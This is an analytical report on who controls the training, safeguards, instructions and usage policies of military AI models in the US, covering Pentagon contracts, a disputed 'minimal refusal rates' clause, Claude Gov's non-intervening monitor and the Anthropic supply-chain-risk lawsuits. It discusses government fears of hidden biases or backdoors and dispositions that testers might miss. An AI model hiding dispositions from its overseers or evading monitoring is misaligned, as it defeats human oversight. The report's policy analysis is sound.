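This reasoning is much less convincing for changes to training that take little money or time. The reversals of 2024 to 2026 show that companies give up promises that lose them money or slow them down, but none of those promises concerned how an agent bargains. If a company would readily adopt a method that discourages spite, the researcher's chance of success might be 50% rather than 5%, and a ministry that removed the method would do real damage.

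The cheap changes are also the easiest to test. Researchers could offer several companies a well-tested method that costs almost nothing and see whether they use it in their products. If the companies ignored it while governments took no interest, there would be little reason to blame the military for developers' loss of influence. If the companies adopted it, researchers could then check whether they kept it in the versions they sell to armed forces.

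## Who decides how military versions of AI models behave

A company that adopted a conflict-reducing training method would still have to apply it to the model that soldiers use. Whether it could do so depends on who controls that model's training, built-in safeguards and instructions, and the usage policy in the contract. The best evidence comes from the United States, because lawsuits and leaks have exposed parts of the government's contracts with AI companies.

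### How the companies became military suppliers

In 2024 Meta opened its Llama models to US defence agencies and their contractors, and US intelligence and defence agencies started using Anthropic's Claude. The Defense Department has used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners since March 2025, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

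In July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, to help build AI agents for a range of military tasks (CDAO 2025). The office called its approach "commercial-first". The department would adapt products that companies already sold, so the companies still did the original training.

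In December 2025 the department unveiled GenAI.mil, a portal meant for more than 3 million soldiers, civilian employees and contractors, with Google's Gemini as its first model. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* that Grok and ChatGPT were added on 31 August 2026, while a dispute over usage limits kept Claude out. All three models may handle sensitive but unclassified data. ChatGPT's military version is mainly for paperwork in areas such as planning, policy and logistics.

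On 1 May 2026 the department, which now calls itself the Department of War, extended the arrangement to its classified networks. Its *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names eight suppliers that agreed to "lawful operational use" of their technology: SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The department also announced that 1.3 million people had used GenAI.mil in five months and written tens of millions of prompts. That is an average of somewhere between 15 and 75 prompts per person, so many of them had probably only tried it.

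Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained in July that the department had told Congress almost nothing else about the eight contracts, and asked whether all the companies had accepted the same terms. Outsiders therefore have to judge from a court record, passages OpenAI published, leaked lines from Google's contract and heavily redacted documents.

### What the released contracts show

The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, published in September 2026, is the fullest account of the July 2025 agreements. It draws on more than 400 pages that the outlet obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit.

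Under all four agreements, the Pentagon and the companies exchange information. The Pentagon may give the companies test datasets, plans for adopting AI, and briefings on missions and threats, partly so that the companies can consider these when they develop and release their technology. The companies brief the Pentagon on how well their models perform and what they expect future ones to do, and they comment on its AI strategy. Google also agreed to lead seminars on responsible AI and to report on how America's adversaries use the technology. Engineers and policy staff from all four companies take part in tabletop exercises, in which participants play through a realistic scenario.

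The Pentagon hoped that this exchange would allow "iterative refinement" of frontier models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. Analysts might, for example, test a model on old intelligence reports, tell the company where it failed and get a better version some months later. Such feedback gives a customer influence over training that the company still runs.

The companies also promised to forecast what might go wrong with their own future models. A company worried about AI agents escalating a dispute could therefore warn the Pentagon as part of its contract, and could propose a tabletop exercise on the subject. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, sees a conflict of interest in this arrangement. Khlaaf told The Intercept that the companies' forecasts so far have offered little evidence and have favoured speculative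 dangers that suit the companies. The same objection could apply to a warning about bargaining agents, since most of the evidence for it comes from simulations.

Under a contract amendment dated 27 February 2026, OpenAI will place its engineers inside the military to help staff install and use its system. The engineers can work in combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US operations in each part of the world.

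The government redacted its descriptions of the work that the Pentagon added to the contracts after July 2025, citing military secrecy and commercial confidentiality. It also redacted the full text of a section called "System Oversight" in OpenAI's February amendment. The Intercept found no such section in the documents on Google and xAI, but the government had not yet handed over those companies' agreements for classified networks, so those agreements could still contain one. The released pages show a lot about how the parties planned to cooperate but very little about who can overrule whom once a model is in use.

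### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

Two of the released documents suggested that the Pentagon wanted to set a model's behaviour by contract. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* describes a version of OpenAI's contract numbered P00003. This version required OpenAI to test and refine "mission models", which it defined as models designed for national security that have "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the government signed a separate document on 6 February 2026, which indicated that OpenAI had agreed that day to an expanded version of P00003.

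OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said that the Pentagon had proposed the phrase in a draft, that OpenAI had rejected it, and that the signed contract did not contain it. But The Intercept had asked only for final, signed documents, and none of those it received was marked as a draft. The Justice Department lawyer who represented the Pentagon in the lawsuit confirmed to The Intercept that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the publication to disregard the confirmation because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate.

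Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon official, then suggested there might be "some stray voltage or wires crossing". He promised to explain fully how the government had released the wrong document, but later stopped replying. Days afterwards, the lawyer said the document was not the final version and the correct one would follow, but gave no date. Another Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase did not appear in any active contract with OpenAI. The 27 February amendment has a section on mission models under the same heading, but the government blacked out the text.

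Both parties now deny that the clause is in force, and nobody has produced a final contract that contradicts them. However, OpenAI's own account confirms that the Pentagon asked for it. At least some officials evidently see a model's willingness to refuse as a product specification for the customer to set.

A low refusal rate would not necessarily make an agent more aggressive. In the strait example, an officer might ask an agent how to respond to the rival's patrol boats. A model that never refuses will draft an ultimatum if the officer orders one. If the officer leaves the choice open, the model might still recommend a phone call, and the officer could not predict that recommendation from its refusal rate. The disputed clause would have removed a safeguard against some orders, but the company would have kept much of its influence over the model's advice.

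### What the court found about Claude Gov

The best evidence about a finished military model comes from the August 2026 ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that Claude Gov keeps some of the commercial version's three layers of protection.

The first is alignment training, which makes a model follow human values and intentions more reliably. Anthropic trains Claude Gov, so it can still use these techniques, but the ruling does not describe how Claude Gov's training differs from the commercial model's. In 2025, commercial Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. The court attributed the refusals to the agency's use of the commercial model instead of the tailored one, which suggests that the government version refuses less.

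The second layer, safeguards that monitor how the model is used, has nearly disappeared in Claude Gov. In the commercial product, these safeguards look for harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a monitor that gives prompts a risk score, but it can't block a request or change an answer, and Anthropic can't see the scores. Even a very high score wouldn't alert the company that an officer had used the model for something Anthropic had forbidden.

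That leaves the usage policy, which the court calls "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic cannot enforce it by technical means or directly observe what the department does.

Anthropic also can't access, alter or shut down a deployed model once it has handed it over. It can change the model's behaviour only by training a complete replacement. Before a replacement goes into service, the department and outside cloud providers test it on prompts that resemble real work, comparing its answers with a baseline and with what people would say. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests, but it responds to the department's feedback.

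This arrangement could protect a disposition towards compromise. If Anthropic had given Claude Gov one, the company could not later weaken it in the deployed model, even under pressure. The department could reject the model or tell it to behave differently, but would probably have to notice the disposition first. Its testers would easily find a flat refusal to draft ultimatums, but they might miss a slight preference for talking, or notice it and approve of it.

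### Safeguards at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI describes a very different arrangement in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which it published the day after signing the February deal. Under the three red lines it lists, the military may not use OpenAI's technology for domestic mass surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or to automate high-stakes decisions about people, as a social credit system would.

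To enforce these limits, OpenAI says it has full discretion over its "safety stack", the filters and monitors that run beside the model. The department can use the models only through the cloud, not on "edge devices" such as a computer on board a drone, where OpenAI could not supervise them. This lets OpenAI run and update classifiers, which are programs that flag forbidden requests. OpenAI staff with security clearances also stay involved. OpenAI criticized other companies for reducing their safeguards and relying mainly on usage policies, which is a fair description of Claude Gov.

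If this account is accurate, OpenAI could notice a breach and act on it. In the strait example, it might be able to stop an agent from sending an ultimatum that no human had confirmed. But the published passages do not specify who sees the alerts on a classified network, or what happens when OpenAI and a commander disagree. The redacted oversight section may cover this. It is also unclear how long the terms lasted. In July, Warren asked whether OpenAI's wording was still the same after the May agreements.

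Google accepted looser terms in April. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) cites a report that the company agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research institute LawAI, told Nolan that Google would have to remove any safeguard that stopped the government from doing something lawful. Bullock also warned that OpenAI had made less of its contract public, and that other passages in the contract might undermine the company's assurances.

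The contracts are hard to rank by strictness because they differ in both the uses they permit and the technical control the developer has. Anthropic fought hardest to limit what the military could do with its model, yet it had almost no technical way to enforce those limits. OpenAI allowed the military all lawful uses of its models but claims much more control over the software around them.

### Who writes the instructions

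AI companies have the least say over the instructions that military users give a model. The War Department says that users of GenAI.mil had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents by May 2026. Each agent needs a description of its job, and a company would struggle to review so many descriptions even if its contract allowed it to. Vincent reports that the military version of ChatGPT includes custom GPTs, which let users give the chatbot their own standing instructions. Anthropic can't see the prompts that the department sends to Claude.

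OpenAI's engineers inside the combatant commands could be an exception. An engineer might help an officer set up a planning agent and suggest that it stop and ask before it proposes a threat. This would influence the design, though on a small scale. An engineer who spends every day helping a commander may come to share the commander's priorities.

### What the usage policies allow

Anthropic had relaxed its usage policy for the Pentagon well before their dispute. According to the California court, by January 2026 the policy allowed the military to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That month Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an any-lawful-use clause in every contract for AI services, and Anthropic refused to drop the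 two remaining bans.

OpenAI's contract permits "all lawful purposes" and adds limits that largely follow existing rules. For example, its models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Such a limit could weaken if the department rewrote its policy. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to the rules as they stood at signing. The published text only partly supports this. Its sentence on testing gives the date of the department's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, but its sentence on human control refers to department policy in general. Warren points out that no US law forbids the department to use lethal autonomous weapons.

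OpenAI and the department changed the wording of their contract after signing it. On 2 March, amid heavy criticism, they added an explicit ban on deliberately tracking Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. They also agreed that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate contract.

Google's contract has similar but weaker language. eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'* quotes a passage in which the parties agree that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Experts told Nolan that this passage places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. The contract also denies Google any right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions.

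None of these published limits concerns threats, escalation or bargaining. An agent could advise an admiral to threaten a blockade and draft the message for the admiral to sign without crossing any of OpenAI's red lines. The companies used what leverage they had to seek limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. As far as the public record shows, no company has asked the Pentagon to limit how an agent conducts a dispute, so it is unclear whether the Pentagon would agree.

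### Claude, Maven and the Minab school strike

US forces put these arrangements to use in combat in the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. They planned strikes with the Maven Smart System, a targeting and command program made by Palantir. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how an officer can select a target that AI has detected, compare the forces available to strike it by time, distance and fuel, order the attack and watch the result. Palantir's documentation lists generative AI as one of six basic capabilities, along with computer vision and others, so a model like Claude is only one component of the system. By March every combatant command was using Maven, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

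*Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Claude to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) says that Claude and other tools in Maven ranked targets and helped match weapons to them. Grok also had a role, according to a government legal brief described in Outlook India's *US Military Deployed Elon Musk's Grok AI For Iran Airstrikes*.

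The simulations are the most relevant to AI conflict reduction. If a model wrongly predicted that an enemy would keep fighting whatever happened, it could make an offer to negotiate look pointless. There is no detailed public account of what Claude simulated or whether any commander acted on the results.

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that the White House counted more than 13,000 in the first 38 days. Several teams can review targets at once, so these figures do not measure how long anyone spent on each. But Jack Shanahan, the retired general who created Project Maven, warned in June that officers who make more decisions may not be making the right ones. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former US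 official, says the military uses such systems mainly to produce as many valuable targets as possible. The systems do not assess whether faster strikes help to win a war. The military chose what to use them for, and a developer could not have changed that by training Claude differently.

On the first day of the war, a missile hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed about 120 children. When Bloomberg asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about Claude's part in the strike, he said he did not know, because the company could not see how the military had used its models. He also said that the use had not violated Anthropic's policies, since a human makes the final decision. The Next Web notes that these answers are hard to reconcile. Amodei may have been relying on the rule itself or on what officials had told the company, but the court's findings imply that Anthropic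 could not check for itself.

Accounts of the cause differ. The sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people who worked from outdated information, even though newer satellite images showed added walls and a separate entrance. Early on, heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reported that a chatbot such as Claude had apparently not played a decisive part in choosing the target. International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) reports that a Pentagon review also found that outdated intelligence contributed, along with cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm and reliance on Palantir's system. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) also reports that investigators counted AI-assisted targeting among the contributing factors. The Pentagon had not released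 the review by late November, and the public evidence does not tie the strike to a specific error by Claude.

The military may be unable to tell what AI contributed to an attack. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that a military spokesperson said in March there was "no way of knowing" whether AI had been used in particular airstrikes. This is a serious problem for anyone trying to make military agents less prone to conflict. Even if Anthropic had changed Claude's training for that purpose, neither the company nor the military could easily have found out whether the change made a difference.

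### Which layers developers still control

The table compares the three companies whose terms are best known.

| Layer | Anthropic (Claude Gov) | OpenAI (February 2026 terms) | Google (April 2026 terms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Anthropic trains each version, and the department tests it before use | OpenAI trains the models and refuses to supply any without safety training | Google trains the models |
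| Safeguards | A monitor that cannot intervene, with scores hidden from Anthropic | OpenAI claims full control | Google must adjust them on request |
| Instructions | Military users and contractors | Military users, with help from OpenAI engineers | Military users |
| Usage policy | Two remaining bans, which Anthropic cannot enforce technically | All lawful purposes, with three red lines | All lawful purposes, with no veto |

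Training is the only layer that all three companies clearly still control, and it is where a developer would discourage spite or install a surrogate goal. The return argument's second premise, that state control displaces developers' choices, therefore looks too strong for the United States in 2026, though it is much closer to the truth for instructions and usage policies. A researcher who wants to influence military agents through an AI company should focus on what the model learns before the company hands it over.

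The department has other ways to influence training. It can reject a model that fails its tests, ask for refinements under the 2025 agreements, or give the work to a more accommodating supplier. Its list of suppliers for classified networks includes Reflection, whose open-weight models the department could retrain itself.

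## Whether a developer can refuse the military: Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic is the only frontier AI company that refused the Pentagon's terms and then sued the government. Its case tests the second premise of the return argument, that state control displaces developers' choices on matters relevant to conflict. Anthropic kept the limits it had insisted on, and the Pentagon gave most of the work to other companies.

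### From a contract dispute to a blacklist

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Defense Department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI portal. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, officials told the company it would have to drop all its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could pick a target and fire on it without a human decision.

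Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand a general rule on 9 January 2026. In a strategy memorandum, he told officials to put "any lawful use" language into all of the department's contracts for AI services. In one heading, he promised "Hard-Nosed Realism" instead of "Utopian Idealism". The rule probably left his negotiator, Under Secretary Emil Michael, little room to make an exception for Anthropic, since other suppliers could have asked for the same.

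Michael and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft clauses from December to early March. The court found their tone consistently respectful, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Both sides were blunter in public. Amodei published an essay in January that called for "bright red lines" on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Hegseth said the department would not use models that "won't allow you to fight wars".

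Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said many other vendors had never raised them. He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, its partners and other agencies, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

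The two threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, took this as a sign that the government did not really fear sabotage. The threats do not quite contradict each other, though, because a military that depends on a supplier it distrusts might want to compel the supplier now and replace it later. Hegseth chose to exclude Anthropic, which was easier because he had other vendors and because it is unclear whether the Act lets the government demand an unrestricted model.

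Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments that relied on it six months to do so. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred every military contractor from "any commercial activity" with the company. Just Security objected that Hegseth's statements went far beyond the secretary's legal power, which is a narrow one to protect the most sensitive military systems. The government later conceded in court that it had no legal basis for banning contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic.

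Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### The Pentagon's case against a vendor's veto

The Pentagon's best argument is that an unelected company like Anthropic should not make military decisions. Voters choose the president, who appoints the defence secretary, and both must obey the laws that Congress passes. If a supplier can forbid a lawful operation that the commander has ordered, it has a power that the Constitution gives to other people. Hegseth accused the company of trying to seize this kind of "veto power".

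Michael also raised a practical worry in a sworn declaration. He said that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them in real time if it needed an exception to a red line. An officer facing incoming missiles can't wait for a company to answer the phone. Lin pointed out that Anthropic had been offering to relax its limits, since without exceptions the ban would have been absolute. But the offer would still have required someone at the company to make a decision in the middle of a battle.

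The department also denied that it wanted to do what Anthropic had forbidden. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* quotes Pentagon spokesperson Sean Parnell, who said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". If so, keeping the two bans would have restricted the military very little at first. A government that intends to behave well can still reasonably object to having a contractor police its conduct.

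The war with Iran began the day after Hegseth's announcement, while the military was still using Claude. Anthropic's two bans did not visibly hinder the campaign, which is evidence against any claim that they were already unworkable. It is weaker evidence about later wars, in which commanders may have more use for autonomous weapons.

### Anthropic's case for keeping two limits

Anthropic's main argument against using Claude in autonomous weapons, as Amodei told the department, was that the model could not yet do this work reliably and that a mistake could have grave consequences. He said that Anthropic based its proposals on its knowledge of how its models fail, and that it was not second-guessing the military's expertise. Similarly, a manufacturer that certifies a missile only for certain temperatures is not claiming authority over the air force. On this reasoning, Anthropic could lift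 its ban on this use once a model passed the right tests.

Anthropic argued that existing law has gaps because AI makes possible forms of surveillance that legislators did not anticipate. For example, an agency might lawfully obtain people's location records, purchases and public posts, but have too few analysts to combine them for a whole country. AI could combine them, and a contract clause permitting every lawful use would allow the agency to use it that way. Anthropic also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. OpenAI seems to have recognized part of the problem, since it later amended its own contract to ban tracking Americans with purchased data.

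Anthropic weakened its technical case by also objecting on moral grounds. It said that giving up the limits would "contradict our deeply held values", an objection that no test result could resolve. The Pentagon could reasonably wonder whether the company would ever accept a weapon as reliable enough. The department also has its own testers, so even the technical dispute was partly about whose judgement should count.

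The weapons ban is the restriction that affects conflict between states. If a person has to approve each attack, both sides have more time to notice a mistake before they respond to it. People concerned about AI conflict therefore have a reason to want such a rule, whether a company or a government writes it.

### The argument that trained-in values are a security risk

The Pentagon's objection soon went beyond the contract. Michael warned in a four-page memorandum on 2 March that the military would be operating a "black box" that was controlled by a hostile company and might contain "hidden biases or backdoors". The memorandum was the government's only analysis supporting the designation.

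A backdoor would let Anthropic interfere with Claude after delivery, while a hidden bias would already be in the model when the military receives it. The government stopped pressing the backdoor claim when it could not support it. In a later court filing, the department said Anthropic might secretly change a model before delivery to suit the company's own moral and policy views. Lawfare describes the same concern as a fear of undisclosed guardrails based on the company's private view of morality.

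Anthropic's training methods give this argument some support. The appeals court majority noted that Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written constitution of general principles, such as balancing helpfulness against avoiding harm. Amodei has said this gives the model an identity, character and values. Testers can check a list of forbidden tasks one by one, but general principles also affect answers to questions nobody thought to test.

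Suppose an admiral in the strait dispute asks Claude for advice, and it recommends calling the other side before threatening a blockade. The advice might rest on good evidence about the opponent, or it might come from a general preference for talking that Anthropic trained into the model. The admiral would have trouble telling which, and might resent finding out later that it came from the trained preference.

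The argument's main weakness is that it applies to every supplier, because all frontier models acquire dispositions in training, including models trained to refuse almost nothing. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other black-box model. Its remaining objection was that it did not trust the company, and Lin found that this distrust was based mainly on Anthropic's public criticism. The Pentagon could answer that trust matters most when a buyer can't fully inspect a product. But it had tested every version of Claude before using it, and did not claim that its audit of Anthropic's technology had found any tampering.

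This part of the dispute matters more for AI conflict reduction than the two contract limits because it concerns training, which developers most clearly still control. In Michael's view, a preference for compromise that the department's tests miss makes the model dangerous. Lin also read the department's filing as a concession that Anthropic could not have escaped punishment by signing the contract. A company that accepts every lawful use could therefore still be suspected because of how it trains its models.

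Researchers who want military agents to be less prone to conflict have a strong reason to be open about their methods. If a company documents such a disposition and invites the department to test it, officials may ask for its removal, but they may drop the company as a supplier if they discover the disposition themselves.

### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth made two designations under different laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. The company sued twice on 9 March because the newer law sends challenges straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, but a D.C. Circuit panel ruled against the company two to one on 25 September.

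| | Lin, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. 3252, on the military's sensitive information systems | 41 U.S.C. 4713, part of a 2018 law on federal supply chains |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Whether Anthropic met the definition | No | The department had ample support for deciding that it did |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
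| Whether Anthropic had a fair hearing | No, it should have had notice first | Yes, it had prompt notice and a chance to respond |

In the order, Lin interpreted the older law as a defence against covert sabotage and hacking. Anthropic had stated its terms openly and offered to leave, which a saboteur would be unlikely to do. Lin also found that the department had broken its own rules. The risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with the company. The department also had to consider less drastic measures, and nothing in the record showed that it had.

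Lin reasoned that since Anthropic cannot alter Claude once the military has it, any danger would have to come from a future model, which officials could test and reject. The government's own account had moved in this direction. On 17 March, Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation, but his second declaration, a week later, discussed only the risk from updates.

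The D.C. Circuit had asked in April whether Anthropic could affect its models "before or after" delivery. The law firm Jones Walker noted that the technical case for the second designation would also fail if these judges read the evidence as Lin had. But the majority found Anthropic's influence through training sufficient, whether or not it had access after delivery. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic encodes restrictions into Claude, that these had stopped Claude from doing tasks government users requested, and that the department could not be sure it would perform as needed.

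Katsas had hinted at this at the May hearing. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) quotes his remark that it hardly mattered whether the court considered the current model or the next one, because AI in three months would be "totally different". Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Neomi Rao, who joined his opinion, calling the technology "a fundamental black box".

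Part of the majority's evidence is weak. Courthouse News reports that the Pentagon cited tasks Claude had refused to do for the department and for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The CDC had been using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The majority also cited a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation. Lin found that the dispute began with a comment by one Anthropic executive to another supplier, and that Amodei had told the department before the designation that the company had no objection.

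The rulings therefore conflict mainly over how far judges should trust the department's assessment of the technology. Lin wanted a concrete reason to think that Anthropic would abuse its influence. For the majority, it was enough that Anthropic had that influence and the department had grounds for concern. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, quotes the majority's view that the president and the secretary must decide "how best to balance the competing risks".

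### Whether Anthropic was punished for speaking

A company that wants to refuse the military needs to know whether refusing quietly would be safer. The two courts reached different answers because they compared what happened with different alternatives.

The D.C. Circuit looked at periods when Anthropic had spoken but not yet given a final refusal. According to the majority's account, quoted in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Anthropic had called for restrictions on AI since its founding, and the department had still given it a contract worth up to $200 million. Negotiations continued even after Amodei's January essay, and the department acted only when they broke down. All three judges had already said in an April order that the refusal had prompted the designation, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines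 to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

Lin considered the two years in which Anthropic had kept its limits without a public fight. During that time, the department gave the company a Top Secret clearance and had only praise for it. Officials first raised a supply-chain risk after newspapers reported the disagreement. Michael's memorandum also complained that Anthropic had become "increasingly hostile" in the press.

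Neither years of advocacy nor years of restrictions led to the designation on their own. However, the department did not demand all lawful uses until late 2025, so the earlier calm is weak evidence that it would have tolerated a quiet refusal. Anthropic would probably have lost the contract even if it had refused quietly, but publicity may be why it was also labelled a threat to the country.

### The dissent and the petition for rehearing

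Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented from the D.C. Circuit's ruling. Reason reports that she thought the law did not authorize the action against Anthropic, and so did not address the free speech question. (The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse summarizes the dissent as arguing that Anthropic fell within the law's definition of a risk, but this is almost certainly a mistake, since that would have been a reason to join the majority.) At the hearing, Henderson had seen no evidence of malice, called the designation "a spectacular overreach", and noted that Congress wrote the law to deal with hostile nations and other bad actors.

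Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its reading, although Congress had given its own account of the threats it meant to address. The wording does help the government, because "any person" is much broader than "an adversary". The law also covers anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a product's design, and a judge who reads that phrase alone could apply it to much ordinary engineering. But the phrase sounds more like a description of an attack when it is read beside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function".

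On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had apparently not decided by 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argued that it would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. That record is encouraging for Anthropic, but three cases are a small sample.

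Both rulings stand until the court acts. Under the newer law, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of its own contracts and subcontracts. Lin ruled against the older designation, Hegseth's ban on outside business, and the orders under which several other agencies stopped using Claude.

### How the Pentagon replaced Claude

On 5 March, the department's chief information officer told its components to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks within 180 days, by 1 September. Three weeks later, Lin blocked the older designation but did not require the military to keep using Claude. The D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the newer one. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the court weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against interfering with the military's supply of AI during a war. Courts may be least willing to protect a developer's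 limits during a war, when those limits matter most.

The department quickly found replacements among its other suppliers, and by September it had reportedly moved about 90% of its classified work to other models. Even a company whose model had "exquisite capabilities" could therefore delay the military by only about six months, and Claude remained available for much of that time.

The replacement was less complete for Anthropic's newest technology. In April the company announced Mythos, a model unusually capable at cybersecurity, and offered it to selected organizations for defensive work. Lin's order cites news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, began deploying it around that time. White House officials also met Amodei to discuss working together. Although the government had called Anthropic a national security risk, it was willing to deal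 with the company when nobody else had an equivalent product.

A developer with a clear technical lead has more room to refuse, but the government also has more reason to compel it. Hegseth could drop his threat to use the Defense Production Act because other companies were ready to take the work. If only one company had a model that the military considered vital, officials might try to force it to cooperate, even at the risk of a legal fight.

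### What the refusal achieved

The clearest result was that the military changed suppliers. There is no public sign that it gave up any use of AI because Anthropic objected. The department said from the start that it did not want to do the two things the company had banned, so it is hard to tell from its later conduct whether the bans had any effect.

Anthropic probably had some influence on the wording of its rivals' contracts. OpenAI's and Google's terms both mention surveillance and autonomous weapons, the two subjects on which Anthropic had held out. But both companies accepted all lawful uses, which Anthropic had refused to do. The Pentagon seems to have been willing to write down limits as long as the supplier did not claim the final say.

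The dispute's effect on the law was mixed and may harm other developers. Lin's ruling protects companies that criticize the government during contract talks. The D.C. Circuit's ruling gives officials a way to exclude a domestic supplier for restrictions it builds into its product. The trade association CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that this leaves contractors less certain of their legal position. Congress had not passed a law against lethal autonomous weapons by July.

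The dispute also showed other companies how much business they might lose by refusing the military. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its defence-related revenue by 50% to 100% and its total revenue for 2026 by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns, and one partner switched to a rival model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. After the September ruling, *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, an article by lawyers in Law360, suggested that government contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

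Anthropic nevertheless kept growing. The government cited April and June reports of rising revenue to argue that the designation had done no real damage to the company's reputation. Lin gave this little weight because the court had already blocked most of the measures by then. The growth suggests that a company with enough commercial customers can survive losing the Pentagon's business, but it does not show whether the company could survive a boycott by every firm that works with the Pentagon.

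Much of what outsiders know about military versions of Claude comes from evidence in the California lawsuit. That evidence gives anyone who wants to change how military agents behave a better idea of where a company can intervene.

The case suggests a distinction, relevant to the return argument's second premise, between choices made by one developer and choices shared by all of them. The Pentagon replaced Claude with other companies' models, without rewriting Anthropic's choices or forcing it to retrain Claude. That was enough to remove the limits that only Anthropic had insisted on. Switching suppliers would not remove a disposition that every supplier's models shared, because the replacements would have it too. A developer that wants its choices to survive therefore has more to gain from persuading its competitors to adopt the same training than from holding out alone.

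## Whether government control reaches models sold to everyone

A company makes both its commercial and its military versions from a common model. A government that controlled suppliers' common models could remove even a disposition they all shared. If states shape only the versions they buy, developers still design most of the world's agents and do the original training of the military ones. The return argument is close to correct if states shape the common models too.

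### The June 2026 order on new models

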